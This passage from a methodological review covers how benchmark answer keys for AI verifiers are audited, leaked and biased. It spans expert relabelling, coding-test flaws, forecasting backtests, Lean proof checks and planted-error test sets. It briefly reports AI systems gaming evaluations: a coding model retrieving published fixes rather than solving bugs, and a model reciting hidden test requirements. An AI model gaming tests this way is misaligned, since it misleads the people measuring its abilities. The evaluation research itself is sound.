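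But the first audit corrected none of those 16 shared errors, because the procedure reopens only disputed claims. The 16 made up more than half of the 28 errors that remained. A new challenger that gets such a claim right can reopen it. Only 13 errors were left at the end, so the later audits must have corrected at least 3 of the 16.

### Are the revised labels still independent?

When a specialist revises a label after reading a model's argument, the label is no longer independent of that model. This matters most when comparing verifiers. On the final labels, DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 scored 83.4% and the best competing system scored 69.1%, but DeepFact-Eval had been able to challenge the labels in two rounds and that competitor in none. If a specialist accepted a wrong verdict from DeepFact-Eval, the mistake raises its score and lowers the score of any competitor that gave the right answer.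 Resolving only the mismatches adds to this bias.

These effects may not explain the whole 14-point lead, since a wrong agent seldom misled the specialists in the first audit. But they make the 83.4% hard to interpret. DeepFact-Eval differs from the final labels on 16.6% of claims. If 9% of those labels are wrong, the same rate as on the hidden items, DeepFact-Eval's error rate could range from about 7.5% to 25.7%. If the wrong labels tend to repeat its mistakes, its error rate is at least 16.6%.

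The hidden items are what keeps the procedure from being circular. Their answers didn't come from the specialists or the challengers, so a rise from 87 to 130 correct answers can't be just growing agreement between the two. Nor can it come only from the specialists becoming more suspicious. Rejecting everything would have given 120 correct answers, so the specialists must have recognised at least 10 of the 23 supported items. (The 80.4% after the first audit doesn't rule this out, because it is below what blanket rejection would score.)

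The study had no control group of specialists who rechecked their labels without seeing a model's case, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the model's evidence and how much from simply looking again. Huang and colleagues did simulate sending the specialists only a random quarter of the disputes in each round, and accuracy after three rounds was then 76.2% instead of 90.9%. This shows that the audits mattered, but it doesn't separate the two effects.

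### From hidden items to ordinary claims

Ordinary labels may have improved less than the labels on the hidden items, for several reasons. A model helped choose the supported items, so the hidden set leaves out true claims that models tend to reject. The researchers also planted the hidden errors, whereas AI systems made the ordinary ones unintentionally, and a related verifier may make the same mistakes. One of the three systems that wrote the reports came from OpenAI, and all three challengers ran on OpenAI models.

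Many ordinary claims are also less clear-cut than planted errors. One report called reinforcement learning, a way of training AI through trial and error, "the most promising approach" to scheduling projects under uncertainty. The specialist marked this claim inconclusive because recent surveys had not shown that the method was better than the alternatives. Another specialist could reasonably have chosen a different label, and planted errors don't test that kind of judgment.

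About a month after the audits, the specialists relabelled the ordinary claims and matched their earlier labels 92.7% of the time. This measures their consistency, but it is weak evidence that the labels are right, partly because the specialists could see all the agents' verdicts and explanations while they worked.

Better evidence is hard to get because specialists who work without models miss many errors, and using models helps them catch more but makes their labels somewhat less independent. A partial solution would be to reopen a random sample of undisputed claims and give a specialist the best case for each possible verdict, without revealing which verdict the model had supported.

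### Rescoring on other datasets

Huang and colleagues also used audits to argue that DeepFact-Eval's scores on older datasets understate its accuracy. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with labels based on the abstracts of research papers, DeepFact-Eval matched the label on 159 of 188 claims, or 84.6%. After an audit of the 29 disagreements, the researchers estimated its accuracy at 94.7%.

In 12 of the 29 cases, they judged that the abstract didn't justify the label. For example, SciFact labeled "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as true, but the study behind it had found only that common variants of the CHEK2 gene showed no convincing link to the disease. In the other 17 cases, experts compared the dataset's evidence with the verifier's without knowing which was which. They couldn't decide in 7 cases, sided with the verifier in 4 and sided with the dataset in 6. The researchers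 then applied the verifier's rate of 4 in 10 decided cases to all 17.

| Disputed cases counted as right for the verifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.6% |
| The 4 that experts decided in its favour | 86.7% |
| Those 4, and the 12 with poorly supported labels | 93.1% |
| All of these, and 3 of the 7 undecided cases | 94.7% |

Most of the improvement therefore depends on the 12 poorly supported labels. A label can be right even if the evidence given for it is weak, so these cases don't prove that the verifier was right. Nobody audited the 159 agreements, and if the dataset and the verifier shared a mistake on 5% of them, the estimate would fall to about 90%.

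Some of the disagreements may not involve an error. SciFact's labels depend on what a particular abstract reports, while DeepFact-Eval searches the wider literature. One claim was that ADHD drugs don't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events. The abstract supported it, but DeepFact-Eval rejected it, citing newer studies with longer follow-up. The label is correct if it is meant to record whether the abstract supports the claim, but it may be wrong if it is meant to record whether the claim is true.

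The result for Factcheck-Bench, a set of claims from AI answers to general questions, is weaker. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the labels on 36 of 200 claims, and an audit by the verifier's own developers raised its accuracy from 82.0% to 93.0%. They attribute 32 of the 36 disagreements to problems with the labels, but counting all 32 in the verifier's favour would give 98%, so the basis for the 93% is unclear. Some of the labels do look wrong. For example, the claim that computing with an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy was labelled false. Other labels involve matters of opinion, such as whether China's Olympic success has been "remarkable".

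The most convincing audit was of ExpertQA, a dataset in which experts had judged the accuracy of AI answers in their own fields. The verifier, DeepFact-Eval, disagreed with 90 of 200 labels. The researchers set aside 14 of these sentences because they made no checkable claim, then gave a random 30 of the other 76 to new experts. These experts saw neither the label nor the verifier's verdict, and they agreed with the verifier in 28 cases. They were allowed to use AI tools, which may have pushed them towards the verifier's answers, but the result is still strong evidence that many of the disputed labels were wrong.

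The three audits support the view that when a capable verifier disagrees with an older dataset, the dataset is often wrong. They don't establish the verifier's overall accuracy.

*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) is a corrected set of questions about long documents. Its corrections come from questions where one AI system gave a confident answer that was marked wrong. The paper calls these questions a "biased slice" and therefore gives no error rate for the whole set. In about 95 other cases, a capable system disagreed with the answer key, but the reviewers left the key unchanged because they couldn't prove it wrong.

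### The safeguards

Huang and colleagues recognise that repeated revisions could gradually fit the labels to the habits of the challengers and auditors. One protection is to hide where each answer came from, as they did on SciFact and ExpertQA. The main audits lacked this protection because the specialists could tell their own label from the agent's.

The researchers also number each version of the labels and publish the accepted changes. Anyone reporting a score has to name the version used, and anyone comparing verifiers over time should use one frozen version or rescore the old verdicts. Versioning makes bad revisions visible and reversible, though it doesn't prevent them. It would also let an outsider rescore every verifier on the specialists' original labels to see how much a ranking depends on the audits.

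For future versions, the researchers plan to rely mainly on AI agents as auditors. In their tests, an agent auditing another agent's verdicts was more accurate on the hidden items than the agent it audited. To limit drift, they will start an audit only when a new verifier is more accurate than the current labels on the hidden items, and experts will recheck the labels once revisions have changed more than 5% of them (about 31 claims in the test set).

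These rules depend heavily on the hidden items, which become less useful with repeated use. The original specialists have now seen the answers, so testing them again would require new items. A verifier could also improve on 143 items, most of which are planted errors, without improving on ordinary claims.

### Errors in widely used answer keys

Other audits confirm that expert review doesn't guarantee a correct answer key. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks widely used to measure AI coding ability. Its answer key is the automated tests that decide whether a model's solution is right. Three experts reviewed each task before the set was released in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had often failed. At least six engineers examined each task, and they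 found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that required details the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a model had often failed, but even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the full set would be flawed. Because the audit covered only tasks the model had often failed, it was also unlikely to find tests that wrongly pass a bad solution.

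OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a later audit did look for such tests in a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own opinions before seeing any AI analysis, whereas DeepFact's specialists did so only in the initial round. The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, or 34% of the whole set, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests could pass an incomplete solution. The engineers didn't review the 445 unflagged tasks, so the audit could have missed broken ones. Mixing some unflagged tasks in with the flagged ones would also have shown how often engineers call a sound task broken.

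The effect of choosing cases because models failed on them is easiest to measure on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because people have relabelled all 50,000 images in its validation set. According to one relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 image classifiers on the set and found that 61% of the images they all got wrong had a wrong label. An auditor who generalised from those images alone would overestimate the rate of wrong labels more than fivefold. The 11.1% figure is also uncertain, since another team's relabelling put the share at 15.7%, and the two relabellings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images.

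Guo also corrected an audit for the auditor's own mistakes. Without seeing the official labels, one person labelled a sample from ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that a strong model had failed to classify. For the images from outside ImageNet, this person's labels implied that 41% of the official labels were wrong. Guo estimated how many wrong labels the person had missed and raised the figure to 57%.

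Checking every item avoids selection bias but still leaves cases that nobody can settle. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They accepted 668 as released, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. These counts don't give the share of wrong answers, because some revisions changed only the explanation. Leading models' scores rose by about 30 to 40 percentage points on the questions where the problem or answer had changed. Part of that rise could reflect the models' influence on the revised answer key, because the reviewers had used models' answers as one source of evidence.

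## Answers fixed outside the models

An answer key is harder for models to influence if its answers come from future events, unpublished questions, or a program that gives the same result whoever runs it. Such an answer is held-out ground truth if it was not in the training data, the verifier can't look it up during the test, no related model produced or filtered it, and nobody used it to tune the verifier. If any of these conditions fails, a good score may show only that the verifier resembles the key.

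### How answers leak

A verifier that saw the answers in training can repeat them without judging the claims. Suppose a verifier is right on 80% of new claims but has memorised the key's answers to 30% of a test. It will score 30% + 70% × 80%, or 86%, and get credit for memorised answers even where the key is wrong. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a small Qwen model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six mathematics and science tests. It averaged 53.3% on those tests, compared with 42.5% for a version trained on 15,000 ordinary examples.

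A verifier that searches the web may find the answer key there. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older set that many exam-preparation sites have copied, the agent opened pages containing both the question and its answer nearly a quarter of the time. It answered 97.5% of the largest group of these questions correctly, compared with 87.3% of the whole set. The researchers estimate that such leaks raise scores by up to 4%. Similarly, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* found that a model taking coding tests often retrieved the published fix for a bug instead of working one out.

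A related model can also shape an answer key. Scarinci and colleagues, for example, used the majority verdict of an AI panel to decide which labels went unchecked. A developer who goes further and discards every case on which the models disagree also removes many cases that would have exposed a mistake.

Tuning leaks answers more slowly. If a developer tries 20 versions of a verifier on the same 400 cases and each is really 90% accurate, the best score will be about 93% by luck alone, assuming the scores vary independently. The top-scoring version just happens to match this answer key most closely, so its advantage will vanish on new cases.

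### Claims about the future

For a claim about the future, researchers record the verifier's verdict before the answer exists, usually as a probability, and score it once the outcome is known. If two models both rate an event as likely and it doesn't happen, both lose points.

ForecastBench runs such a test continuously. As the research group Epoch AI explains, its "market" questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, and a program generates its "dataset" questions from databases of share prices, conflicts and other statistics. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Always answering 50% gives 0.25. The *Brier Index* converts this to a more readable scale:

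Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

A perfect forecaster scores 100 and a constant 50% forecast scores 50. ForecastBench also adjusts its scores for the difficulty of the questions.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) by July 2026. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. A tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus compared people and AI systems on the same live questions. According to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points.

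A single outcome rarely proves a forecast wrong, since an event with a true probability of 80% fails to happen one time in five. Researchers therefore check many forecasts together, for example by testing whether about 80% of the events given an 80% chance happened. If a verifier's probabilities are far from the observed frequencies, its forecasts are in error regardless of what other models predict.

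Waiting for events takes weeks or months, so researchers often *backtest*. They ask about past events and try to hide everything published after a chosen date. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* with FABench, 287 yes-or-no questions posed as if on 1 July 2026. One question was whether the first official estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. The quarter had ended, but the figure did not come out until 13 August.

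The agents could search an archive of news pages saved before 1 July, along with live web pages that an AI reviewer judged to have been public by then. The reviewer saw neither the question nor the answer. An earlier system's filter could see the answer, and it withheld a legitimate prediction about an award because the prediction had come true. FABench's reviewer blocked 16% of about 300,000 pages. When the researchers had it recheck 3,087 pages with more effort, it found 14 that it had wrongly let through.

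The five best agents scored 57 to 58 on the Brier Index. On the 54 questions that also had a market price, the top three did slightly better than the market. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant 50% forecast. Some of those events were probably just surprising, but the researchers also traced failures to specific mistakes, such as following a public consensus that turned out to be wrong. The team could see the outcomes when writing some of the questions, so the answers may have influenced what they asked.

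### Where forecasting tests go wrong

The dates in a backtest can reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the question was settled by 2025 can deduce that the answer is no. At least 10% of the questions in one published dataset had shortcuts like this.

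Search engines' date limits also let later information through. A search restricted to the first nine months of 2024 returned a page dated January that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. Developers' stated training cutoffs are approximate, and Paleka and colleagues treat a model's release date as the only strict limit. Most of the models in FABench came out after 1 July, but without search the best of them scored only 55, which suggests that they had not learned the outcomes in training.

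Questions that depend on the same event provide much less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election with two equally likely winners. A forecaster that reports those odds answers 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. One that treats a candidate's victory as certain gets either 0, which is perfect, or 1, which is the worst possible score. If several models treat different candidates as certain to win, one of them will get a perfect score by luck. Two models that pick the same loser will also appear to share 100 errors, although they share only one. Testing forecasters over several separate periods reduces this problem.

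Someone also has to decide what happened. Polymarket has settled some questions wrongly or controversially, and Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool supplied the outcomes. If the tool and the forecaster make the same mistake, the forecaster's wrong answer is scored as correct.

Scoring against real outcomes can still reward similarity. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on market questions, so they can copy it. Dominus (*The Copier Line*, 2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had scored worse than the price, and that none had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. A forecaster that resembles the crowd will therefore rank highly without adding any knowledge. To detect this, Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring how much a forecaster improves on the crowd.

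Good forecasts are only indirect evidence that a model can tell whether a document supports a claim, because most of what verifiers check isn't about the future.

### Private answer sets

For claims about the past and present, an answer key can stay held out if its owner keeps it secret. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, has a public leaderboard but keeps its questions private, publishing only examples that don't count towards the score. Other owners encrypt their questions or ask developers to promise not to train on them. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes having a trusted third party run the test. OpenAI recommends protecting published files with passwords and having developers filter out any text that contains a *canary string*, a unique marker that identifies test material.

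Outsiders can't check a secret answer key for mistakes. Secrecy can also fail without anyone noticing, since testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's computers.

The most direct way to detect a leak is to search the training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched a large public collection of web text and found contamination in 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers more often test what the model has memorized. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the ID of a task from SWE-bench Verified, the model reproduced details of the official solution, including the exact line numbers.

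*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a simple and convincing test for leaked questions. The researchers gave four public base models some solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash then wrote the next questions in the test, in order and with the official answers, and copied the misspelling "examble" in one programming problem. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced both the complete question and the reference answer. They recalculated each model's average over 20 tests with every leaked item marked wrong.

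| Base model | HumanEval programming problems leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 74% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last in the recalculated scores. These scores may be too low, because a model could have solved some of the leaked items without having seen them. But a model can also learn from a test without being able to recite it, so a low leak rate doesn't prove that a score is unaffected by leaks.

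Comparing scores on a public benchmark and a fresh version of it can detect subtler effects. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 published programming tasks and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. Testing a model that could not have seen the originals would show how much, but the study didn't include one.

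Other evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to explain by difficulty. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying how high or low each voice could go. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave the exact ranges that the hidden tests enforced. It mentioned apparent hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so in 1. An AI judge made these counts, so they are less certain than the Bach example.

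A team could test a verifier on new claims written to match an old public set in topic and difficulty. If the verifier does much worse on the new claims, its score on the public set probably reflected familiarity with that set.

### Running code against tests

For computer code, a test can replace a model's opinion. It runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. If a verifier accepts a program that fails a sound test, the verifier has made a false acceptance, even if every other model accepted the program too. Passing a test is weaker evidence that a program is correct, because faulty code can also pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that some tests never run the part of the program that changed, and others run it but accept results that only look right.

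The SWE-ABS team wrote additional tests for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had passed the originals, or about 20%. If a verifier had rejected one of those solutions, it would have looked wrong until the new tests were added.

Some of the new tests were also wrong. Before the main evaluation, the team inspected every task and found 53 whose new tests required behaviour specific to the official solution. The team corrected or removed these tests, but the 20% is still a disagreement between two sets of tests. The new tests must be right for it to estimate how much faulty code the old tests passed, and the team manually classified only 100 of the rejected solutions.

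OpenAI's audit of tasks that its o3 model had often failed shows how tests reject correct code. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features missing from the description. One task described a single bug, but the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once and written tests for all of them. Models often fixed the described bug and then failed the tests for the other two. Such tests measure similarity to the official solution, much as a comparator model measures similarity to itself. The expected outputs therefore need checking as carefully as Knight and Leveson's reference program did.

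### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics allows a stricter check. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in complete logical detail, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) contains nearly two million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to sensibly read. The kernel applies the same rules no matter who wrote a proof, so the use of AI tools to help with these proofs doesn't weaken them.

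The guarantee depends on the kernel being correct. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that a flaw in the kernel could let someone prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The guarantee also depends on the software around the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a command report success without a kernel-checked proof. At least three proofs claimed by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. A careful evaluator therefore also runs an independent kernel and confirms that the theorem proved is exactly the intended one. Both checks are among the criteria that *ProofVMM* (2026) takes from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard.

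No kernel can check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum," which means that some point in the set has a value at least as high as every other point's. If the Lean version doesn't require the set to be nonempty, the statement is false, because an empty set has no such point. If it reverses the quantifiers, so that for every point there is some point with a value at least as high, the statement is trivially true, because each point's value is as high as itself. The kernel would accept a proof of this trivial version, and a reader who saw only the word "verified" would believe that someone had proved the real theorem.

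Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such faults in five sets of Lean problems and their published variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings, and machine-checkable certificates confirmed 398 of them as faults. Many of the variants are copies of one another, so these numbers don't give an error rate. A typical cause is that Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 with natural numbers.

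These faults can lower or raise scores. The researchers corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Statements weaker than intended can raise scores. The AI system Aristotle solved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems by proving an easier version that someone had written down by mistake, and nobody noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof.

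Models can help look for mistakes in the Lean translation, but their judgment is not a reference standard. On a set of 92 problems with known faults and corrections, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the mismatches between the ordinary wording and the Lean version, but only 24% of its warnings were right. A person still has to compare the two statements, because if a model approves the translation instead, the result again depends on a model's opinion.

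A formal proof also answers a narrower question than many verifiers do. If the formal statement matches the original claim, a checked proof shows that a verifier was wrong to reject the claim. Showing that a verifier was wrong to accept a claim takes a counterexample or a proof of its negation, because failing to find a proof doesn't show that the claim is false. A verifier that grades a student's written argument may be right to reject it even if the claim is true, because the argument may contain a mistake.

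### Judgments with no answer to hold out

No event, program or proof can settle whether an essay is elegant or which of two replies is more helpful. Keeping the material private still prevents models from memorising it. According to OpenAI, experts privately write the tasks for GDPval, a test of professional work, and trained reviewers grade the results, but these grades are still the reviewers' judgments.

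An evaluator can report how often a verifier agrees with qualified people and how often those people agree with one another. Suppose a verifier chooses the same essay as an editor in 70% of comparisons, and two editors choose the same one in 72%. The verifier then agrees with an editor almost as often as another editor does, so its 30% disagreement rate is not an error rate.

Some errors can be proved even in judgments of quality. A verifier that prefers whichever essay it reads first will contradict itself when someone swaps the essays. Many judgments of quality also rest on facts that an evaluator can score separately, such as whether a quotation is accurate or a program runs. Sometimes an evaluator can replace the judgment with a prediction, such as which of two articles more readers will finish. No model can know the answer in advance, but the more popular article may not be the better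 one.

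## Test cases chosen to make a verifier fail

A held-out answer key can miss a serious weakness if few of its cases trigger it. Suppose two verifiers both accept any claim that credits a real finding to the wrong paper, and one claim in a thousand has this fault. A random sample of 300 claims has a 74% chance of containing none with the fault, so it would probably miss the weakness. Choosing cases where the verifiers disagree wouldn't help, because both accept these claims. But testing the verifiers on 20 such claims, written for the purpose, would expose the weakness.

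### Errors that a model repeats every time

Some weaknesses are also hard to find by questioning a model repeatedly. Tan and colleagues call an error *self-consistent* if the model repeats it in every extra answer. They tested a detector that looks for variation between answers, along with three other kinds of detector, on both these errors and errors that varied. The scores below are ranges across four models and two question sets, and guessing scores 0.5.

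| What the detector uses | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own judgment of its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Variation between repeated answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| A trained probe of the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Adding a probe of a second model's activations raised the last detector's score on self-consistent errors in all eight comparisons, to between 0.81 and 0.93. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters helped. But these probes were trained on labelled answers, and they did worse on a collection of questions they had not trained on.

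Reasoning before answering makes a model's remaining errors more uniform. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which changes nothing else about the model. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question matched more often with reasoning on. For the smaller model on graduate-level science questions, the rate rose from 65% to 77%. Reasoning also reduced the share of questions that the models got wrong on more than half of their attempts, from 37% to 14% on average across the comparisons. A verifier that reasons may therefore make fewer errors, but repeated questioning is less likely to reveal the ones that remain.

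### What makes a test case sound

Software engineers have long used deliberate errors to check whether their tests catch mistakes. In *mutation testing*, a tool makes one small change to a working program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the tests again. If every test still passes, the tests have probably missed an error. The tests must also pass on the unchanged program, because a test that always fails would otherwise seem to catch every error.

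A test case for an AI verifier needs a correct answer that doesn't depend on any model's opinion. The answer may be known from how the case was made, as when someone changes a number in a sentence that quotes a table, or it may come from an independent proof, such as a calculation or the output of a program.

A planted error may not make the result wrong, and a verifier that accepts a harmless change has not made a mistake. Some mutations leave a program's behaviour unchanged, and changes to a text can be harmless too. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) used a language model to plant errors in 74 scientific papers. When the researchers checked 40 of these errors by hand, they judged 33 to be real, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors at all.

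The other part is an untouched *twin*, the same case without the planted error. A verifier that rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test with only planted errors. Adding a few correct cases doesn't lower that score enough, since rejecting all of DeepFact's hidden items would still have scored 84%. The twin also has to be correct, which is hard to guarantee when it is a real scientific paper.

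Researchers should also avoid keeping only the cases that one family of models fails, because such a selection distorts comparisons between models.

### A hundred planted errors and their twins

In an invented example, someone takes 100 true claims and changes each one to make it false. A verifier and a comparator then judge all 200 versions. Their verdicts on the 100 false claims are as follows.

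| | Comparator accepts | Comparator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Verifier rejects | 4 | 66 | 70 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

The verifier also rejects 20 of the 100 true claims, so it has made 30 false acceptances and 20 false rejections. Showing that these are errors doesn't require the comparator, because the correct answers were set when the test cases were built.

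The comparator shows how many of the false acceptances are shared. If the two models' errors were independent, both would accept about 8 of the false claims (30% × 28%), but both accept 24. A team that examined only the disagreements would find 6 of the verifier's 30 false acceptances and miss the other 24. Those 24 are shared errors, though some of the overlap may come from planted errors that are hard for any model to notice.

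The twins also help interpret the 70 correct rejections. If the verifier rejects both versions of a claim, it may have objected to something other than the planted error. This could apply to up to 20 of the 70, so the verifier told the false version from the true one in between 50 and 70 of the 100 pairs. Reporting how many pairs received two correct verdicts would give the exact number.

### How selecting failures skews comparisons

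Writing hard cases is laborious, so researchers often generate many cases and keep the ones that a model fails. Suppose verifiers A and B each misjudge 10 of 100 cases, with 4 in common. If the researchers keep only A's 10 failures, A scores 0% and B scores 60%, although they are equally accurate on the full set. A third verifier that also makes 10 errors but shares 8 of them with A scores 20%. The ranking then reflects how few errors each verifier shares with A.

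*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured how filtering a test set against one model changes the scores of 18 models. The researchers used each model in turn as the "adversary" and removed the cases that simple classifiers could solve using that model's internal representations. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The ranking of the models depended on the adversary, and a model did especially badly when it shared a base model with the adversary. The filtering also tended to keep cases on which human annotators disagreed.

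Using a panel of models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a benchmark that keeps a question if fewer than half of four models solve it. When exactly one of the other three models solves a question, the benchmark keeps it only if the fourth fails, so taking part can only lower the fourth model's score. On a set of programming problems, Li found that the penalty persisted when panel members answered in a different prompt format. When half of a panel came from one line of models, related models outside the panel were also at a small disadvantage.

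Researchers can check for this bias, and it can be negligible. *M-GATE* chose questions that tricked models from five developers. It then checked whether each developer's models did better on the questions that would have qualified without that developer's model. OpenAI's models did no better, and Google's improved by 0.022 on the benchmark's scale, less than the random variation between runs.

A case that is hard for one model may be only slightly harder than usual for others. *MedPRMBench* (2026) contains errors planted in medical reasoning. Its hard subset includes only questions that GPT-4o-mini answered incorrectly in all eight attempts and that met other criteria. Nine leading models scored an average of only 1.5 points lower on this subset, which *MedPRMBench* describes as a model-dependent stress test.

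Choosing test cases because a verifier fails them also picks out faulty test cases. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in descriptions of machine-learning experiments and removed the items that some models found easy. Reviewers with graduate training checked 210 items. They confirmed the flaw in 93% of those that at least two of three top models had solved, but in only 66% of those that all three had missed. Where they did not confirm a flaw, they often felt that the change was a reasonable alternative. All three models missed the same 290 of the 1,858 items in the final set. If the 66% holds for all of these, about 100 of the apparent shared errors may not be errors.

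### Errors planted in scientific papers

*Tampered ML* uses matched twins. Each item pairs an experiment from a published paper with a version containing one planted flaw, such as training on data that should have been reserved for testing. The typical change affects 2% of the text. Models had to choose the sounder version twice, with the order reversed the second time. Anthropic's Opus 5 chose correctly both times on 78% of items, where guessing would score 25%. (Some of the researchers work at Anthropic.)

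Requiring a correct choice in both orders lowered some models' scores considerably. Opus 4.6 was right in 66% of single comparisons but in both orders on only 43% of items. Most verifiers see only one version, which is harder. When the models rated each version separately, Opus 5 gave the original the higher score 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that chose the flawed version had often detected the flaw but treated it as standard practice or gave credit for the detail around it.

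Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested AI reviewers on whole papers. They took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all posted after the tested models' training data ended, and had a model insert 357 errors. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a changed sign in a minor term, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100%. Twelve AI reviewers then read the altered papers and a clean copy of each. The table gives the share of errors that four of the reviewers found in the astrophysics papers.

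| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence instruction | 4% | 13% | 2% | 27% | 12% |

The reviewers did badly on misrepresented citations, which the overall scores don't show. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built, did best partly because it always retrieves the cited papers. Claude Code could have retrieved them but never did. In machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature better, GPT-5.5 found 58% of the citation errors without retrieving anything, compared with 81% of all errors.

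The clean copies provide weaker evidence than a twin with a known answer. Zubeldia and colleagues report that, for most reviewers, fewer than 10% of comments on clean papers were false alarms. This doesn't measure how often a reviewer objects to a sound paper, and a published paper may contain real errors that nobody has found. Models also judged most of the comments. For mathematics, the team decided which objections were false using the checking module from Skepthical, one of the reviewers under test.

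Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* His first set was too easy, so he began deleting important information as well as changing it. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Seven errors escaped all eleven systems. If the systems had missed errors independently, there would be less than a 2% chance of even one error escaping them all.

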